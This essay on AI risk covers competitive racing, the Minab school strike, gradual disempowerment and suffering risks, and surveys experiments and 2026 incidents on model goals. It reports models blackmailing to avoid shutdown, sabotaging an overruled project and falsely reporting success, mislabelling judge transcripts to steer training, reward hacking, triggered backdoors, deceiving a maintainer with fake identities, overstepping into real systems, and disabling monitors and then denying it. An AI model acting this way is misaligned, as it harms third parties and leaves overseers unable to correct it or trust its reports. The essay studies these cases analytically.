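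### Why rivals cut corners

Companies often know that they are taking risks, and take them because a rival will. Game theorists call the basic problem a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. If both are cautious or both rush, they split it equally. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each firm that rushes adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each firm 80. Their average payoffs are then:

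| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 4, B gets 64 |
| **Firm A rushes** | A gets 64, B gets 4 | A gets 18, B gets 18 |

A does better by rushing whether B is cautious (64 instead of 50) or also rushes (18 instead of 4). The same is true for B, so both rush, which creates a 40% chance of a disaster that neither wants. Each gets 18, but would have gotten 50 if both had been cautious.

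Rushing gains a firm 30 in market share, whatever its rival does, but raises its expected loss by a fifth of what it would lose in a disaster. Rushing is therefore worthwhile only if the firm would lose less than 150 in a disaster. A law that made firms pay for the harm they did to others could raise that loss above 150, and each firm would then choose caution out of self-interest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that countries can do this at home through regulation and liability, but no authority can impose it on rival states.

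An existential catastrophe would also kill or disempower the people making the decision, so their loss would be far more than 150. But if a firm's leaders value their own survival at 10,000, they will still consider rushing worthwhile if they think it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the risk. Whoever is most optimistic about safety will therefore rush first, and more cautious rivals may follow if they think they would make a safer leader.

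The payoffs are invented, and real rivals are not always in a prisoner's dilemma. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. A government with that policy prefers caution as long as its rival is cautious. This would be like lowering the 64 in the table to 45. Reliable inspections might then be enough to keep both sides cautious.

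Rivals are also more likely to cooperate when they expect to meet again. In the original table, a firm that breaks an agreement to be cautious gains 14 once, then loses 32 in every later round if its rival retaliates. Each firm therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it sees at least about a 30% chance of another round after each one. The prospect of future rounds helps less in a race that both sides expect to end with one permanent winner. Still, Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rival countries did agree to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and to protect the ozone layer in the Montreal Protocol.

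### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). By this account, nobody meant to kill schoolchildren, although the war itself was deliberate.

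The AI was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders find and choose targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), it helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If so, Minab is closer to Perrow's kind of accident than to a malfunction. A careful analyst with a few hours might catch a small fault like an old image, but at this pace far fewer people would have had time to look.

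The cause is still in dispute. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* noted in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The leaked findings list AI as one cause among several, so headlines that blame AI alone overstate them. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated intelligence long before they had AI.

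Even if Palantir's denial is true, AI could still have contributed. Software can process its data correctly while its speed encourages commanders to approve more strikes than their staff can check. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

There is little evidence that AI has made targeting safer either. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced it, though that alone doesn't show AI was the cause.

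The death toll at Minab was tens of thousands of times smaller than the threshold for a catastrophe, but a similar combination of old data, high speed and too few people checking could be much more dangerous in a system that warns of a nuclear attack.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their future without any accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

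Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most work. Employers who keep human staff lose business to those who don't, so wages fall and a strike no longer threatens anyone.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and on AI officials, police and soldiers. They have less to gain from a healthy and educated population and less to fear from an angry one.
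3. AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and believe. Ideas can then spread because they suit the machines and companies that distribute them, even if they are bad for people.
4. The means of correction weaken together. Voters who want to restrain companies need a responsive government and reliable news, but companies can use their wealth to influence both.
5. Eventually people can't command enough resources to change course, and in the worst case they can't even feed themselves.

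Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose, for example, that people now earn 60 of an economy's total income of 100, and AI makes the economy ten times larger. If their share falls to 10%, they earn 100, so they are richer than before but have much less influence. If it falls to 1%, they earn 10, so they are far poorer and would also be competing for land and energy with buyers who have 99 times as much money.

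Oil states are a partial precedent for the second step. Governments funded by oil need less from taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. This suggests that disempowerment is avoidable, although Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff it, and an AI-run government might not need human staff.

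One objection is that AI systems that do what their owners want would leave those owners in charge, which would concentrate power but not take control away from humanity as a whole. Obedient systems could also warn people about where things were heading. Both points seem right, but competition limits how much the owners' control and the warnings help. An owner who overrules a profitable AI for the public good may lose business to one who doesn't, so nobody may be able to act on the warnings.

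*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. A society in serious decline might be unable to keep building chip factories and power stations. This objection is stronger against scenarios in which society collapses than against one in which the economy booms and people stop mattering to it.

### Harms that make each other worse

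In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales combines these routes with several others. His threat model is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. Some of the harms, such as cyberattacks, are deliberate, but nobody has to intend the combined result. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits.

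Harms that a society could handle separately can do lasting damage if they coincide. Suppose a society can handle 10 units of trouble a year. It can manage a wave of cyberattacks that causes 8 units, or a wave of unemployment that causes 8. If both come in the same year, 6 units go unhandled. If the unhandled trouble then reduces the society's capacity to 7, it can't handle even one such wave the following year.

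Bales describes four ways AI could reduce this capacity. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Constant emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peak exhausted British hospitals. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and so have little reason to fix them. And disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

From there he sees three possible routes to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. Control could pass to AI systems that compete for their owners' narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as economic output. Or a weakened society could fail to stop an AI takeover that a healthy one would have defeated. Because of this last route, unintended harms matter even to someone who worries only about misaligned AI.

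One harm can also reduce others. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would prevent other damage. His model doesn't estimate which effect would be larger, so it gives a reason to look for dangerous combinations of harms but not a probability of catastrophe.

### Severe harm or existential catastrophe

It would be very difficult for an accident to cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places and under very different conditions, and that some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others. Anyone who argues that an accident could cause extinction has to explain why no intervention would work and why nobody anywhere would survive or adapt. Survivors of an accident would not face a hostile AI that could search for them. Many accidents would also cut off the electricity that the AI systems run on.

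Such a failure could still kill millions, especially if it set off a nuclear war or released a dangerous pathogen. Survivors would probably rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) rates a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as extremely unlikely, but relies on a single earlier analysis for this.

Gradual disempowerment does not have to overcome these barriers, because it can become permanent while everyone is still alive. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count it separately. In simplified form, their accounting is

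*P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss | disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)*

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a disaster, a 2% chance that it would lead to permanent loss, and a 1% chance of permanent loss happening gradually, without a disaster. The disaster route then contributes 0.2% and the gradual route 1%. So the gradual route could be the larger existential risk even if a disaster were ten times as likely as a gradual loss.

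The main objection to the gradual route is that institutions have time to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control.

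Institutions sometimes adapt quickly. Within seven months of the Minab strike, US Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures, according to The Yeshiva World. It also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, which may well catch old images that tired analysts would miss but also makes the command more dependent on AI.

Slow change protects well against sudden accidents because people can find faults before a system is widely used. It helps less against gradual disempowerment, which is slow anyway. People could correct disempowerment only if they still had enough power to make institutions respond. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI would remove the leverage workers and soldiers once had, a loss of control could be permanent, unlike earlier ones.

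Nobody has shown that the loss would go that far. It would have to happen in every major country, or at least in those strong enough to dominate the rest, and people would have to miss or waste many chances to stop it. Some people might not consider the result a catastrophe if humans lived long and comfortable lives, although it would still be existential by the definition used here. Kapoor and colleagues' reforms would be easiest to achieve while governments still depend on human workers and taxpayers.

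## What experiments and incidents show about the goals of current models

The arguments that AI systems will seek power are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. But researchers can put today's models in situations where harming someone would be useful, and see what they do. In 2026, several models also acted against real people and companies during tests.

### Capability and propensity

To test a capability, researchers give a model good tools, often switch off its safeguards, and let it try many times. A single success shows that the model can do something, but is much weaker evidence of its propensity to do it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem".

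One difficulty is that tests can miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share *q* of runs, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. After *n* clean runs, we can be about 95% confident only that *q* is below 3/*n*. So after 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day.

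Researchers also have to choose which situations to test without a list of those that models will meet in real use. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, or conclude that nobody in the scenario is real and behave worse. Weak capability can also hide a bad propensity, because a model inclined to commit fraud but unable to attempt it looks honest until a more capable version is released.

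Company safety frameworks base their requirements mainly on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used that year also tied protections to capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring signatories to consider a model's propensities as a source of risk. They must still define their risk levels in terms of capability, but may also include propensity.

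This approach makes sense for misuse, because the user supplies the motive. It is also a cautious way to treat a system that might have its own goals, until someone can measure those goals well. But testing a model against a threshold may not show what the model would actually do.

When a model causes harm in a test, researchers can seldom tell why from the harm alone. An agent that deceives someone while working on a task might be aiming to make that person suffer, which would be malice. It might have some other goal that nobody intended. Or it might show excessive zeal, pursuing its task while giving too little weight to everything else. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

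| Change to the situation | Malice | Another unintended goal | Excessive zeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm no longer helps with the task | Harm continues | Harm continues if it serves the other goal | Harm stops |
| An easy and harmless way to finish the task appears | Harm continues | Harm continues if it serves the other goal | The agent takes the harmless way |
| The opposite action would now serve the other goal | Little change | Behaviour reverses | Little change |

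### How training on bad code produced hostility

The closest thing to malice in a laboratory came from an experiment on computer code. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about hating or hurting people.

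The researchers then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were hostile or otherwise alarming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, and chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

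*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper that builds on the experiment, notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. So the model's hostility depended on whether the assistant in the examples was helping a teacher or betraying a user, and not just on the insecure code.

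Betley and colleagues also trained a version on code that was insecure only when the request contained a particular trigger. That model gave hostile answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it. Anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found it harmless.

OpenAI proposed an explanation in June 2025. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, and an assistant that quietly plants security holes resembles a villain. Training on such examples could therefore make the model act more like a villain in other situations too. OpenAI's researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern in a normal model made its answers more hostile, and weakening it in a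 hostile model improved that model's answers. Because the researchers changed the pattern themselves, this is better evidence that it affects behavior than a correlation would be. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples made a hostile model behave well again.

Researchers trained these models on deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that something similar could happen in training more like its own. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat made a program stop early with a signal that the testing software counted as success. Developers call this *reward hacking* because the model gets the reward without doing the work.

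As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

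The researchers then changed how the training instructions described cheating. In one version, they told the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand their training tasks. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Similarly, a poker player can bluff all evening without becoming a liar at work. If cheating breaks no rule, learning to cheat is less likely to teach a model that it is a bad character.

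Excessive zeal can explain the cheating, but not the hostile answers in Betley's experiment, because those answers did not help with any task. They look much more like malice. Yet most of that model's answers were normal, and a system that was really trying to cause human suffering would be more consistent. The model may have been imitating a malicious character some of the time, mostly in words. Researchers could test this by giving it tasks in which hurting a person would take effort and bring no reward, and seeing whether it kept choosing to do so.

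Together, the studies make an accidentally malicious AI more plausible than it was when the standard arguments relied on hypothetical paperclip makers and chess robots. None of the researchers taught a model to hate anyone. Somewhat reassuringly, a little good training reversed the effect in OpenAI's experiments, but developers have to notice the problem before they can fix it this way.

### The blackmail experiments

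In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive plans to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs.

If we take the behaviour at face value, the harm was instrumental, because the models used blackmail to stay in operation. Blackmail almost disappeared in control runs where no replacement was planned and the company's goals did not conflict with the agent's. Explicitly instructing the models not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

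Many critics thought the scenario was too much like a thriller. It gave the agent a threat, a deadline and a secret, and little else to work with. A language model is trained on many stories in which such a secret turns out to matter, so it might continue the story without having any lasting goal of surviving.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI, criticized research on AI "scheming" more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky was forming sentences, but when he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers or responding to their prompts. The paper argued that researchers on scheming were making similar mistakes. They relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper controls and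 a clear theory, and used words like "wants" and "pretends" too freely.

The criticism is only partly fair to the blackmail study, which ran each scenario many times and had controls. But it does apply to how people discussed the results. We can't infer how often models would blackmail people in real offices from a high rate in one scenario that researchers designed to produce blackmail.

It is also unclear whether the artificial setting exaggerated the danger. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. We might expect the opposite if it had been playing along with a story. However, these statements are weak evidence of what the model believed, because it may have chosen blackmail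 first and then written a statement to fit that choice.

### Changing what a choice leads to

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. It also describes new failures, including in an experiment with the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted.

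The researchers used models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, for example because following it would help a government spy on its citizens. Each judge had to label whether the other model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

In the standard version, the judge also read that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave this way. In the reversed version, it read that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" to train future models out of the behaviour they showed. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so a judge whose only goal was accuracy should have made about as many mistakes in both versions.

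| Judge | Wrong labels when the correct label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels when the wrong label would discourage refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

Some judges gave reasons in their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before it answers. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but that giving it would teach future models not to refuse, and then answered "compliant".

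Neither malice nor zeal fits this behaviour well. The judges did their assigned task badly to protect something else, and reversed their answers when the consequences reversed, which is good evidence of a goal. That goal amounts to keeping future models willing to refuse mass surveillance, and many people would sympathise with it. But nobody authorised the judges to pursue it, and they did so by giving false answers to their developers.

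The effect depended heavily on how the task was set up. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label. When given an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges usually took it, though Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Judge models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the rates don't show which company's models are most honest.

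Lynch and colleagues also placed models as agents in a fictional AI laboratory, where a team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the crucial data with zeros, let the training finish normally, and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked detailed questions. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but nearly always told the team.

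In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so its suspicions don't seem to explain the sabotage, though the sample is very small.

In another scenario, a company founder asked the agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 13. GPT-5.5 was too obedient in those runs, but in some others it was too willing to enforce its own morality, and it leaked the founder's files to a lawyer or warned his investors.

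In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, though it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. Yet both models gave false labels more than 80% of the time in the standard judging task. Good behaviour in one situation is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in another.

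### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model behaves so differently from run to run, it may not have a stable goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

*Error = Bias² + Variance*

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One model answers 3 every time, while another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. If a system consistently pursued a wrong goal, its errors would be mostly bias, while failures that are mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents.

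The researchers found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models tended to be more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often at least as inconsistent as smaller ones. In a simplified experiment, researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that steadily improves its answer. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The paper concludes that as AI takes on longer and harder tasks, its failures are likely to involve more unpredictable behaviour and less of the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

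The high share of variance in models' errors is a useful correction to the picture of AI as a perfect maximiser, but it doesn't mean the risk is low. Suppose a harmful run scores 1 and a harmless one 0, and a model does harm in a share *p* of otherwise identical runs. The squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*, so variance's share of the error is 1 − *p*. By this measure, a model that deliberately betrayed its user in one run out of a hundred would be 99% incoherent, even if it had planned the betrayal carefully.

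A goal can also be consistent while the methods vary, as when a burglar tries the door at one house and the window at the next. Most of the paper's tasks have a known correct answer, so they can't show much about what models would do with a real opportunity to gain power or hurt someone. This makes the incidents of 2026 very informative, even though there were only a few.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

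In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well several models could hack by having them look for a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs involving its Claude Mythos 5 model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering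 to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts.

The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, or told it not to. UK AISI thinks it used deception to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits, which would fit excessive zeal. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

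Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was part of the simulation. If it believed this, it was no more malicious than someone who shoots an opponent in a video game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the situation just before the attack, with every action simulated, and edited the agent's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

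With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it went on attacking when it resumed the task, and did so in every observed run even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

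Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motivation is finishing the task. In the terms of the *Hot Mess* paper, the model's mistakes about the maintainer had a lot of bias.

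This seems to rule out an innocent misunderstanding, but it is weak evidence of malice. The attack was a way to get the data, and the model abandoned it in 22 of 25 runs when its summary contained an explicit order. Someone who wanted the maintainer to suffer would not have cared whether he was in scope. Excessive zeal fits best, though such zeal can be harmful. Deceiving a person to get a test result is instrumental harm if the model recognizes that the person is real, and reckless if it doesn't check.

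A more direct test would be to give the agent the protected data halfway through an attack. If it then stopped, we could conclude that it had been attacking the maintainer to complete its task. If it kept attacking, we would need another explanation.

### How common the behaviour is

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main kind of reason it gave in its chain of thought.

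| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
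| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier or the model were more capable. Counting attacks alone would not reveal this difference.

Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better goals and how much from the models guessing that they were in a test. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for another reason. In 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt, although the attacks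 still went beyond what its task allowed.

### Four more incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In each one, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
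- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. When it discovered its mistake, it stopped.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission because the company had the same name as the imaginary target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

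Anthropic reran parts of the first three incidents with changed evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so carelessness about permission explains its behaviour fairly well. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Mythos 5 was again the most worrying model. When Anthropic showed other copies of it the evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the correct interpretation would have meant stopping. It stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.

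In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September and admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about a similar mistake, though in this case Claude's own words made it look more innocent than it was.

Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness in these incidents, but no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The later UK AISI case was worse in some of these respects, because the agent offered to work with other agents and disguised its activity from the project's reviewers. There is no sign that it was hiding from the people running the test.

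An overeager model can also weaken oversight without any plan to do so. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

How often current models act harmfully is uncertain, since measured rates vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's recreation of the first incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In UK AISI's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests used different definitions of harm and gave the models different choices, so neither set of results shows how likely these models are to act harmfully in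 general.

### OpenAI's disabled monitors

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 are harder to classify, because the agents interfered with the systems monitoring them. On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off automatic alerts to the security team while fixing some testing software. It had an instruction not to send messages while searching a workplace chat program, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts too. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a monitor while copying a program's design from another project. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

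ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the behaviour reflected overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off.

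Neither incident shows any sign of malice, since neither agent used its freedom to hurt anyone. Zeal explains the first one reasonably well, because an agent that takes every instruction too literally might well silence an alarm. The false denial is more troubling. It might have been an ordinary mistake, since agents often describe their own work inaccurately, but an agent with something to hide would say the same thing.

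OpenAI is developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A useful test would give agents a routine instruction that is obstructed by both a safety monitor and unimportant software, such as a tool that times programs. An overzealous agent should remove both about equally often and be equally inaccurate about both afterwards. If agents removed the monitor more often, or lied mainly about it, excessive zeal would no longer be a good explanation.

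## Whether AI could cause more suffering than human cruelty has

By Greenblatt's estimates, malice adds fairly little to the risk that an AI takeover would kill everyone, because an indifferent AI could also do so. But an AI could do something worse than killing people if it kept them alive and suffering, because death ends a victim's suffering.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a *suffering risk*, or *s-risk*, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor point out that many people already consider some lives worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients who responded said that incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed were each worse than death. Their answers were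 partly guesses about conditions they had not experienced, but some people in those conditions do choose euthanasia where it is legal.

### Victims, intensity and duration

A rough formula for the amount of suffering is

*suffering = number of victims × average intensity × average duration*

If total suffering is the number of people multiplied by the duration and intensity of their pain, a thousand people in pain for two years count the same as two thousand people in equal pain for one. Nobody has a unit for intensity, and some philosophers deny that any number of mild pains could be as bad as torture. The formula still helps because a different constraint has limited each factor in human cruelty.

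| Factor | What has limited it | What technology might change | Does this depend on digital minds being able to suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | How many people were alive and within reach, and how many helpers the perpetrators had | Copying minds, settling other planets | Yes, for the largest numbers |
| Intensity | The range of the human nervous system; victims faint, go into shock or die | Designing minds that can feel worse pain than any human can | Mostly, though altering living brains might have some of the same effect |
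| Duration | Victims and perpetrators die, and regimes fall | Healing victims, extending their lives, making regimes permanent | No, but digital minds could also run faster and experience more in a year |

The limit on how long a person can suffer could disappear even if computers never feel anything. Sotala and Gloor imagine a regime that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, or slave owners who heal their victims and then hurt them again. At the same intensity, 30,000 years of torture would cause a thousand times as much suffering as 30 years.

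The largest numbers of victims would have to be *digital minds*, meaning computer systems that can have experiences. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If computers can suffer, and one in a billion of these minds did, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about digital minds. The median answers gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone creates one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Assuming the first one is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, the experts' median estimate was that within five years of its arrival, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare, good or bad, as a billion humans. The experts disagreed about whether these minds'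 lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably included too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

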